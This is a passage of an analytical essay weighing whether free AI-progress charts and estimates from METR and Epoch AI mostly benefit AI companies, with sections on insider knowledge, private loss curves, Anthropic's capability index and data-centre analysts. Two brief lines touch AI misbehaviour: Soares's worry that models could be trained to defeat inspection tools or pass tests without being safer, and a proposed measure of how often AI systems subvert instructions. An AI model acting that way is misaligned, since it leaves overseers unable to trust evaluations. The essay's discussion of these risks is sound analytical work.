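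The same author suspected that the chart had influenced large investments, but admitted to relying on anecdotes: "I've not been in any boardrooms." Much of the public case against the chart also relies on anecdotes. A memo in which a fund cited a METR result as its reason for investing more would be much stronger evidence. Share prices offer another test, because METR sometimes publishes a result well after a company has announced the model. If AI shares moved when METR published, and not just when the company announced the model, that would support the critics. If they didn't, the remark about the stock market would look like a joke, although the chart could still affect private funding more gradually.

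### A misleading chart can still raise money

Some critics think the chart is inaccurate. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the programming tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small, biased sample of people from its own circles. Part of this criticism has applied less since METR's November 2026 update.

Even an accurate chart can mislead people who use it to answer a different question. Roose reports that chief executives have radically changed their strategies because AI might eventually replace whole departments. A company that wants to replace a department needs AI that almost never fails, but the best-known time horizons are for a 50% success rate. METR (2026) says it can't estimate time horizons for 99% reliability without a much larger and better set of tasks, with around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

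A chart this easy to misread can still help the industry, because an AI company benefits from investment whether or not the investor has understood the chart. If the chart leads investors to overestimate AI, they may lose money, but the company still gets its data centre. Regulators who misread it get no such benefit. Errors in the chart, or in how people read it, could therefore strengthen the critics' case.

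METR's results don't always encourage investment, however. Sceptics cited its 2025 experiment, in which AI tools slowed programmers down, as proof that AI coding was mostly hype. Roose reports that a follow-up in early 2026 estimated a speed-up of about 20%. A fair estimate of METR's influence on investors would include any who held back because of the first result.

### What a warning is worth without a plan

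Even slight acceleration would be hard to justify if nobody could act on the warning. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this problem in his answer to Cotra's 2023 survey. He accepted that people probably need to see what AI can do, but he didn't know of any workable plan for responding once dangerous capabilities arrived.

Soares expected one of two outcomes. In the first, developers would train their models in ways that defeated the tools for inspecting them, or carry on into disaster regardless. In the second, people would realise how much trouble they were in, slow down drastically and look for a completely different way to build AI. He would rather have seen people start work immediately on hard limits to AI capabilities and on alternative methods. He wrote that evaluations could help set and enforce such limits, but he didn't expect that to be their main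 use.

He also worried that evaluations would miss the real dangers and create a false sense of security. Even a correct result can do the latter. If an evaluator tells a minister that today's best model can't plan a serious cyberattack, the minister may stop worrying just before a model appears that can. Another critic of evaluations argued that officials would later regret having heard such reassurance.

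Other critics complain that the results don't persuade policymakers. In early 2025, one commenter in an online discussion of a new benchmark wrote that evaluations don't convince policymakers "at all". The activist Holly Elmore argued that no scientific result would replace campaigning, because politicians know too little about AI to understand what a finding means. She thought findings had to come with recommended policies and a way to enforce them. Someone else replied that evaluations also help experts keep track of what is happening. That is true, but it gives little support to the claim that publication mainly helps outsiders.

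An adviser to the campaign group ControlAI went further, arguing that evaluations are only useful if a law stops companies from releasing models that turn out to be dangerous. No outside evaluation had ever blocked or delayed a model, as far as the adviser knew. The adviser also argued that by testing models for free, evaluators had taken on the job of proving that AI is dangerous, when companies should have to prove that it is safe. The adviser recommended that donors consider ControlAI instead, so this was partly a pitch for funding. Readers pointed out that the European Union, California, New York and South Korea had all passed laws on AI, and that it is easier to pass a law requiring tests if somebody has already worked out how to run them.

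Events in May 2026 made it harder to argue that policymakers can't be swayed. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the AI blogger thezvi reports that after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved unusually good at finding security flaws, the White House considered reviewing AI models before release, much as the government reviews new drugs. It then backed away from mandatory tests, but the major AI companies agreed to let the government test their models voluntarily. Soares commented that "policy stances can turn on a dime" once people start to recognise the dangers.

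This episode is a better argument for testing models than for publishing a chart. Officials were reacting to the threat of cyberattacks. METR's estimate for Mythos reached the 16-hour limit of its tasks, and thezvi thought this revealed very little. The companies had also agreed to give their models to the government rather than to publish the results. The US Commerce Department's testing centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, so the government didn't need a nonprofit's website to find out what the latest model could do.

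But tests of individual models don't replace a long-run trend. thezvi complains that officials treated Mythos as a one-off cybersecurity problem and couldn't imagine many more such moments. A chart showing several years of steady progress is one of the few things that might have changed their minds. METR had been publishing such a chart for more than a year, so the officials either hadn't seen it or weren't convinced by it.

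Soares's objection would be much weaker if a company or government agreed in advance to stop at a measured level of capability, and then did stop even though stopping was expensive. It would look stronger if a company reached that level and changed the rule instead of stopping, or trained its model to pass the test without making it safer.

### The Mechanize departure

Public forecasters may also help the industry by training people who later join it. In April 2025 three of Epoch AI's staff left to found the company Mechanize. One of them, Tamay Besiroglu, had been Epoch AI's associate director since it launched. In their announcement, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote that they would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to make it possible to automate the whole economy. They estimated the world's wages at about $60 trillion a year and said they wanted to bring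 about the resulting abundance "as soon as possible".

Mechanize now sells training environments to the leading AI companies, starting with software engineering. In each environment, a model gets a realistic task, such as adding a feature to a program or finding a bug. The environment grades the result, and the grade serves as the reward for reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain, writing in an Epoch AI newsletter, cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments in a year.

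The skills involved are close to a public forecaster's. A benchmark also needs realistic tasks and a reliable way to grade them, but its scores go on a chart instead of into training. Some people who had supported Epoch AI because they feared AI were therefore angry that its staff were now helping to speed up AI. One forum commenter called the departure "a massive burning of the commons". The commenter feared that people would stop talking openly to forecasters who might use what they learned to profit from the AI boom, and that donors would have less reason to fund Epoch AI. Others asked whether Epoch AI should return money it had raised from people worried about safety. Epoch AI shared the announcement and wished the founders luck.

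An Epoch AI employee replied that people will use their knowledge for whatever they think is best, and that hiring only committed safety advocates would create "an intellectual bubble". Forecasts from such a group would be less reliable and persuade fewer outsiders. Several commenters added that Mechanize's founders had been openly sceptical of the usual arguments about AI risk, so they hadn't betrayed anyone. Another asked whether former OpenAI employees who left over safety should use their experience only in ways OpenAI would approve of. This is a good objection to any broad rule about what former staff may do with their knowledge, but it doesn't show that Mechanize is harmless.

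Defenders argued that very ambitious startups usually fail, and that one more would hardly change the speed of AI progress. Mechanize has since found a more modest business that AI companies will pay for, so it's no longer obvious that it will fail. But its customers could use other suppliers. *How to game the METR plot* names Scale, Mercor and Surge as firms they can hire for training data. If those firms could provide equally good environments within a month or two, Mechanize has sped up its customers' work by a month or two at most.

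Free charts did not cause most of whatever harm came from the founding of Mechanize. Its three founders could have learned the same skills at Epoch AI and left to start the company even if Epoch AI had only sold private reports. Their departure is therefore a possible downside of having an organisation like Epoch AI at all, and ending publication would not prevent another. Publication may have contributed indirectly, by making the founders well known enough to attract backers such as the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. But anyone can read a published chart, including a regulator, whereas Mechanize sells its environments to AI companies.

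AI companies could settle much of this by revealing whether Mechanize's environments improved their models more than a rival's would have. Outsiders can't see that, but they could find out where other former employees of Epoch AI and METR now work. If most are at AI companies, that would support the critics' claim about training the industry's staff. The same expertise is also reaching outsiders if as many have joined governments or safety groups as AI companies.

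## What AI companies know that public forecasters do not, and the reverse

AI companies know some things that public forecasters don't, such as how well their own unreleased models perform. But the defence of publishing depends on companies already knowing what the forecasters publish, including about rival companies.

### Two and a half months of foresight

In Buck and Anders's *How useful is the information you get* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates how valuable inside information at AI companies is. He compares seeing everything that employees of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic normally see with knowing now what he would otherwise find out over the next few months, including rumours. His median guess is that the inside information would be as useful as 2.5 months of advance knowledge to someone trying to make AI go well. This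 leaves out the other benefits of working at a company, such as using its newest models for research.

For Shlegeris's purposes, the most important inside knowledge is about safety, such as how a company gives a model a particular character. Knowing what unreleased models can do matters less to him, and knowing about new algorithms has mattered least. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training text, and Shlegeris thinks knowing them earlier would have helped outsiders predict AI progress.

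These examples might suggest a number larger than 2.5, but Shlegeris thinks delays have shortened because competition now pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them. He also doubts that companies have many important technical secrets, since models that anyone can download aren't far behind the best private ones. One reader objected that the downloadable models are much further behind outside coding and similar work. Shlegeris himself notes that the developers of downloadable models probably trained them partly on the output of private models, so the gap in methods is larger than the gap in performance.

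The 2.5-month figure is Shlegeris's guess. He reports that it is close to the median view of the company staff he asked, but he would like someone to do a proper survey. He is also unusually well informed, because researchers at AI companies talk to him all the time, and some have told him things that seemed like leaks of important secrets. The figure would be much larger for someone who relies on newspapers.

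His number cannot go directly into the "months gained" column of the earlier table, because it measures how much the insiders' information is worth, not which subjects it covers. An Anthropic engineer might know how a new Claude model behaves months before anyone outside the company, but know less about Google's chips than a regular reader of Epoch AI's website. The insiders' advantage could be worth 2.5 months overall even if every public chart about rival companies were new to them.

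If time horizons double every 3.6 months, someone 2.5 months behind would think a model with a 40-hour time horizon had one of about 25 hours. Shlegeris notes that the same delay will hide more progress as AI development speeds up.

He expects the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term and then perhaps grow much larger. A company whose AI is speeding up its research could get so far ahead that it no longer needs to release its best models. Outsiders would then see only weaker ones, and company staff might stop gossiping. Companies may also sell finished products that hide how the underlying model works. Laws could reduce the insiders' advantage. California's SB-53, for example, requires companies to report to a state office every three months on the risks from models they use internally.

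Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published detailed test results six weeks later, on 7 April, although it didn't make the model generally available. By the summer it had a stronger, unreleased model that outsiders knew only as "Model 2". Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of whether a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own report described the situation as of 15 July but came out in August, and Mowshowitz thought even that delay now seemed long.

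### What companies measure in private

Until late 2026, one of the companies' most closely guarded measures of progress was pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss shows how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Each p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right piece a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 25% chance would have a loss of 1.39. A lower loss is better. Perplexity, another way to express the same quantity, is e raised to the power of the loss, or 2 and 4 in these examples.

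OpenAI published its pretraining losses on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the urgent need for shared safety standards outweighed that disadvantage. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) presented METR's analysis of the 13 models. The loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

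Outsiders could not have calculated this themselves, because OpenAI had measured the loss on its own private code. They learned of the change about nine months after it began. OpenAI's lead was somewhat shorter than that, because nobody can recognise a break in a trend until several more models have followed it. Outsiders had been using many of these models as OpenAI released them, so they weren't nine months behind on what the models could do, but they hadn't known that pretraining was improving so quickly. That is useful to a rival, which might now spend more on pretraining if it had thought pretraining could improve little further.

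Anthropic followed on 4 December, when Kaplan published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and remarked that "Labs rarely share this kind of data". The curve starts with the first Claude model in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Anthropic's capability score for the November model was well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. Fable 5.2 was at the top of Epoch AI's public scale that month, so readers of that scale could not see how far Anthropic had got.

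The same outlet reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people often overestimate how much computing power the company uses to train a model. He said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP, and many had taken far less. In the spring, one forum writer had suggested that about 10^27 FLOP would fit Epoch AI's long-run trend. Anthropic's staff could have corrected such estimates at any time, but a rival that relied on them might have overspent. The public estimates therefore added nothing to what Anthropic knew about its own models. They gave its rivals new information, but were sometimes wrong and could mislead them.

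Companies also measure how much of their research AI already does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives figures on this, on how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and on how the company divides its computing power. The best-known figure, reported by Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, is that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models provided the ratings behind these estimates. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

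*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of how far AI is taking over AI research. It suggests that third parties could begin to estimate how companies divide their computing power and how many researchers they employ. Companies have to supply the data for most of the other measures, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. Epoch AI's public data is therefore strongest on inputs that leave traces outside a company, and much weaker on what happens inside it.

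AI companies can have private data and still be unsure what it means. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

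METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) argued that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Anthropic's public report had left out much of the company's uncertainty. In its wider assessment of Anthropic, published in November, METR added that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. So even someone with complete access could not have known exactly how fast Anthropic was progressing.

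### Anthropic's copy of the ECI

In April 2026, Anthropic began to measure how fast its models were improving, using a method that a public forecaster had published. It had been using a set of automated research tasks to check whether its models were approaching dangerous levels of ability, but the tasks had become too easy. One task asks a model to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic treated a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up. Anthropic explained in the model's *System Card* (2026) that such tasks could no longer show that a model fell short of dangerous levels of ability.

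For this, it made its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, called the AECI. It combined results for about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, with hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. It fitted the same kind of statistical model that Epoch AI uses.

To see whether progress had sped up, Anthropic kept only the Claude models that had set a new company record. It picked one of them as a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the scores before that point and another to the scores after it, and divided the second slope by the first:

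slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint / points gained per year before it

Anthropic repeated this for three breakpoints and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The lowest and highest came from these figures:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

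The range is wide because few models came after the breakpoints. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were only two months apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later, the same gain would have been spread over three months, and the highest ratio would have been about 2.9. Anthropic also warned that the model's score was uncertain because most of the company's benchmarks were too easy for it, and that a different but reasonable choice of benchmarks could have changed the score.

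Later data supported the lower end of the range. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored about one point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that in November METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

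Anthropic used the slope ratio in a safety decision. Its policy sets a threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one. The company concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, mainly because it had used the model extensively every day and the model did not seem close to being able to replace its researchers and engineers. The people involved said the gains behind the rise in the slope came from human research. Anthropic described their account as its most direct evidence of why the slope had risen, and also the evidence it was least able to share. It added that the slope reflected the models that had helped build Mythos Preview, so the slope couldn't show how much Mythos Preview itself would speed up later work.

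Anthropic had also asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, and the average answer was about four times. The company estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate and offers a guess that a speed-up of about five times in researchers' work would be enough. Anthropic had the survey results, but it had no private formula that settled how to convert them into a rate of progress. The survey also relied on people's impressions of their own productivity, which METR's 2025 experiment had found to be unreliable among programmers.

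In April 2026, Anthropic copied a public forecaster's method and used the forecaster's data to measure its own progress, which weakens the claim that publishing tells companies nothing new. Anthropic already had its loss curve, but that curve leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. But the statistics behind the ECI are decades old, and Anthropic could probably have built a similar index within a few months, though collecting scores for hundreds of other companies' models might have taken longer. Anthropic also used the index to help judge a safety threshold, and did not report that it sped up research.

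### What companies cannot see about each other

A company's private knowledge is mostly about itself. Shlegeris points out that employees have to wait for news of other companies just as outsiders do, although some companies are good at following rumours about their competitors. For example, OpenAI was secretive at first about using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason in writing, and Shlegeris has heard that it wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the technique.

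The Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. ChatGPT surprised the people who built it, though the public's reaction may have surprised them more than the model did. One reader of Shlegeris's estimate added that working at an AI company can make someone less likely to understand the field, because staff who think they know the secret to some AI ability may ignore outside research on it.

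Anthropic used its version of Epoch AI's index when it wanted to compare models from different companies. Kaplan was arguing that pretraining loss alone is a poor basis for limits on AI development. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on his article, lists the losses and AECI scores of four OpenAI models:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
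| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so forecasters can compare the slopes of the companies' loss curves but can't tell from these figures whether OpenAI's pretraining is better than Anthropic's.

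Epoch AI's free index scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, similar to Anthropic's scores for these models, the only two that appear in both lists. Anthropic warns against comparing the two scales directly, and the agreement isn't independent evidence, because much of Anthropic's data on other companies' models comes from Epoch AI. Anthropic therefore relies on a public dataset to assess its rivals' models, even though it has hundreds of private benchmarks.

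Comparison with other companies can also change how a company sees its own progress. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the estimate includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the first is right, Anthropic has sped up less than its own figures suggest, which it could not have discovered by looking only at Claude.

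None of this shows that the comparison changed what Anthropic did. In an online discussion about making companies publish their internal measurements, one supporter argued that publication would make little difference because rivals would race as hard as they could whatever anyone announced. A critic replied that such measurements could speed rivals up a great deal by pointing them towards the right research and helping them raise money. Both were discussing internal data, which is more useful to a rival than a time-horizon chart. A time horizon shows that a competitor's model has improved, while a loss curve helps to show which part of its training improved.

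This may be why companies guard their internal data much more closely. Anthropic let METR see much of its internal data, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for publishing its models' losses despite the real disadvantage to the company, and a METR employee called OpenAI's recent disclosures "amazingly valuable to the public". If disclosures like these accelerate AI progress, that results from the companies' own decisions to make them.

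### Buying a benchmark and competing on one

Public forecasters can make things that AI companies want. OpenAI, for example, commissioned FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, from Epoch AI. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that OpenAI was the only AI company with access to the problems, which had reduced confidence in the results for OpenAI's models. Epoch AI admitted that it had told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked. It has promised to disclose funders in future and to keep ownership of new benchmarks so that it can offer all AI companies equal access.

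OpenAI would have received the FrontierMath problems even if Epoch AI had never published a score. Publishing scores mainly gave everyone else a way to compare models on a hard test, and OpenAI's exclusive access made that comparison less fair. FrontierMath is therefore good evidence that companies value Epoch AI's skills, but weak evidence that they learn from its free charts. The same is true of the tests that METR and Epoch AI ran on Claude Mythos Preview before its release, because Anthropic received the findings privately and used them in its risk assessment.

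A company can boast about its score on METR's chart without using it to plan research, which helps reconcile two conflicting accounts of the chart. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that companies had fought to outdo one another's time horizons, while a commenter writing as a company insider said that METR's benchmark had nothing to do with the company's work on long tasks. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic tells readers that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. It then turns to internal evidence for the question it cares about most, how much AI is speeding up AI development, because public benchmarks can't show this.

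That is one document from one company, and the insider was anonymous and had a reason to play down the benchmark. Still, the insider's account is more specific about research decisions than Roose's, and it fits what Anthropic has published. The evidence so far suggests that time horizons affect how companies present their models more than how they build them.

### Testing whose forecasts are better

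If insiders have the equivalent of 2.5 months of foresight, as Shlegeris estimates, their forecasts for six months ahead should be about as accurate as outsiders' forecasts for three and a half months ahead. This comparison is rough, because he was estimating how useful the information is, not how accurate it makes a forecast. A fair test would ask company staff and well-informed outsiders the same questions on the same day, such as what the highest public ECI score will be in six months, and later compare their answers with the result.

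Such a test should separate questions about a forecaster's own company from questions about its rivals, because insiders may know when their own company plans to release a model, which gives them an unfair advantage. On questions about rivals, Shlegeris's argument implies that insiders should do only a little better than he would. If they did much better, companies would know more about one another than he thinks and would learn less from public comparisons.

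Company leaders' public forecasts are a poor guide to what their companies know. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". The AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. But the three forecasts define the milestone differently, and the AI Futures Project made its forecast later, after seeing METR's report on Anthropic. Company leaders also have an incentive to impress investors, so their public forecasts may differ from what they privately expect.

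## Whether chip and data centre analysts need the public estimates

Chip and data centre analysts probably have less use for the free estimates than any other audience, because their own industry sells much the same information. Large firms can pay to find out how many chips a rival is likely to ship, or when a half-built data centre will have power. Public forecasters also use some of the industry's figures, so the free estimates often draw on the paid analysts' work.

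### What the paid analysts sell

The best-known seller is SemiAnalysis. Its founder, Dylan Patel, says in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that it has 90 people, many of them engineers or former hedge fund staff. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* describes a product that tracks more than 5,000 data centres and over 200 companies, with history from 2017 and forecasts to 2032. The analysts estimate each site's power capacity, how far construction has got and which company uses the building. The user is hard to identify because AI companies mostly rent their computing power. The product also splits the electricity that OpenAI and Anthropic use in each building between training models and running them for customers.

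SemiAnalysis has a second product that covers chips. It bases these forecasts on the equipment in chip factories, the number of silicon wafers going into production and orders for packaging the finished chips. It also estimates shipments to each of more than 60 customers.

The buyers of SemiAnalysis's model are large cloud companies, chip and equipment makers, and investors. Cloud companies use it to compare their building plans with their rivals', equipment makers use it to plan production, and investors use it to decide which shares to hold. Clients get a spreadsheet, a year of quarterly updates and calls with the analysts. SemiAnalysis gives prices only on request, and its ordinary newsletter subscription doesn't include the model.

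SemiAnalysis has competitors for parts of this work. Banks such as HSBC estimate chip prices. The Information, a technology news site, keeps a database of cloud customers for its paying readers, to which it has added OpenAI and Anthropic (Pasricha 2023, *Pro Weekly*).

Epoch AI publishes free data on chip sales, chip owners and data centres, which anyone may reuse with credit. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which announced Epoch AI's data centre database in November 2025, named investors among the intended users, along with researchers, policymakers and the public. Epoch AI also released satellite images it had commissioned. The database is much less complete than SemiAnalysis's appears to be. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%.

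### From a satellite image to a number of chips

Epoch AI describes its method in enough detail for readers to follow one estimate from start to finish. Its researchers first find a site through news reports, permits or satellite images. A large data centre looks much like a warehouse from above, but has rows of cooling units and backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

A data centre's cooling capacity indicates how much power its computers can draw, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Images of one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gives these towers a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which works out at about 212 megawatts,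 so the estimate from the fans was less than 1% too low.

The next steps turn cooling capacity into chips:

IT power = cooling capacity / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / power per installed chip

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The power per installed chip includes the chip's share of the server and network around it. For the whole Omaha site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives an IT power of 237 megawatts, computing power equal to 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and a capital cost of $9 billion. Epoch AI calculates the cost by multiplying the IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, a rate it assumes for every site, so the cost adds no independent information about Omaha.

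Satellite images can't show which chips are inside a data centre, so Epoch AI usually infers this from what the owner bought in the previous quarter. A wrong guess can cause a larger error than miscounting a cooling fan. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an installed H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a newer GB200 about 2,090, but the GB200 has the computing power of 2.53 H100s. A 100-megawatt site could therefore hold 69,000 H100s, or 48,000 GB200s with the computing power of 121,000 H100s. If the site held GB200s, an analyst who assumed H100s would miss more than 40% of its computing power.

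SemiAnalysis's clients have an advantage here because its estimates of shipments to each customer help to show which chips went where. It also estimates who rents each site, whereas Epoch AI labels Google DeepMind's use of Omaha "speculative". SemiAnalysis obtains some records of power use through freedom-of-information requests, which is more direct than counting fans. It has also examined far more sites, but both organisations otherwise rely on similar public evidence, including permits and satellite images.

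Epoch AI says its estimate of a site's IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. For OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, it had six sources, which gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147. Epoch also has a model that estimates power from a data centre's cooling equipment. It once mistook the cooling units at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin for a different type and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't work on many Amazon data centres because they have no obvious fans outside.

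The paid and free estimates sometimes disagree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, which compares several trackers, found that Epoch AI expected Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. A SemiAnalysis client might therefore check the free estimate before spending billions, even if SemiAnalysis is usually more accurate. How useful that check is depends on how independent the two estimates are.

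### Borrowed figures

Public estimates of chip sales often aren't independent of analysts' work. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing the company's reported quarterly revenue among the types of chip on sale, then dividing each share by an estimated price. The prices come from news reports and from analysts, including SemiAnalysis and HSBC, and they make a large difference to the result. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

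Epoch AI estimates how many chips Huawei shipped by combining other analysts' estimates. Clients who already pay those analysts learn almost nothing from the result. Epoch AI's free estimate is more useful to people who have seen only one of the others, or none.

The paid analysts should also have their estimates earlier. Epoch AI's method for Nvidia starts with revenue, which Nvidia announces after the quarter ends. SemiAnalysis starts with factory production and works forward to shipments and then revenue, so it can estimate sales before the chips leave the factory. If its production data is accurate, its clients should know about a rise in shipments months before Epoch AI can calculate it. But this description comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells the estimates, and a fair comparison would need the dates and errors of its past forecasts.

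Epoch AI's estimates of AI companies' computing power also rely on information that others had first. Its figure for Anthropic at the end of 2025 is based mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. The Information supplied the figures for Anthropic's cloud spending. But Epoch AI noticed that the two sources were hard to reconcile, because the memo implied that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, while Anthropic had spent only 42% as much on cloud computing. Epoch AI suggested several explanations, such as cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year. It also checked the result against its own estimate of the chips at Amazon's Indiana campus. An investor who had read only the memo would have had the most important number, but wouldn't have known that the spending figures gave a reason to doubt it.

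### Estimates against company figures

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic had kept most of its accounts private until then, so the filing is a good test of outsiders' earlier estimates.

Public estimates of Anthropic's second-quarter results were close on revenue but much too low on profit. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* assembled what was publicly known, including a projection of $10.9 billion in revenue and $559 million in operating profit. Actual revenue was $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), and operating profit was $974 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Profit is harder to predict because it is the small difference between two large numbers, so a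 modest error in revenue or costs can make the estimate badly wrong. Anthropic then made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so the second-quarter profit was also a poor guide to the next quarter's result.

The figures for 2025 also seem to have been about right. Epoch AI used press reports of $4.5 billion in revenue and $6.8 billion in cloud spending, or 66 cents of revenue for every dollar of computing. Tully gives 67 cents for the final quarter of 2025, though this is only a rough check because it compares a full year with a single quarter.

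Outsiders did much worse on Anthropic's future spending. In September, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) counted more than $180 billion of commitments to buy computing power in Anthropic's own announcements. A month later, the S-1 listed contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. The amended filing in November put its commitments at $895.4 billion. New deals and different definitions explain only some of this difference. By the end of June, Anthropic had already signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Those leases alone far exceeded the total AllMind found in announcements more than two months later.

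This is the figure a chip maker or power company would most like to know, because it shows future demand. Satellite images are little help until land clearing starts. Each supplier knew about the contracts it had signed, but not necessarily about other suppliers' contracts.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Since a Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of a Hopper, Epoch AI's estimate of their combined computing power was about 7% below his. Epoch AI had adjusted its price assumptions partly to fit Huang's statement, so the comparison is not a blind test. Its *Changelog* records another such adjustment after a bug fix had pushed the Hopper total too high.

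Epoch AI's forecast of spending by the largest cloud companies was a fairer test. In February 2026 it projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they spent $156.1 billion. The forecast was off by less than 1%, but any competent analyst could have made it by extending the trend in figures that these companies publish every quarter.

| Quantity | Outside figure | Company figure | Error |
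|---|---|---|---|
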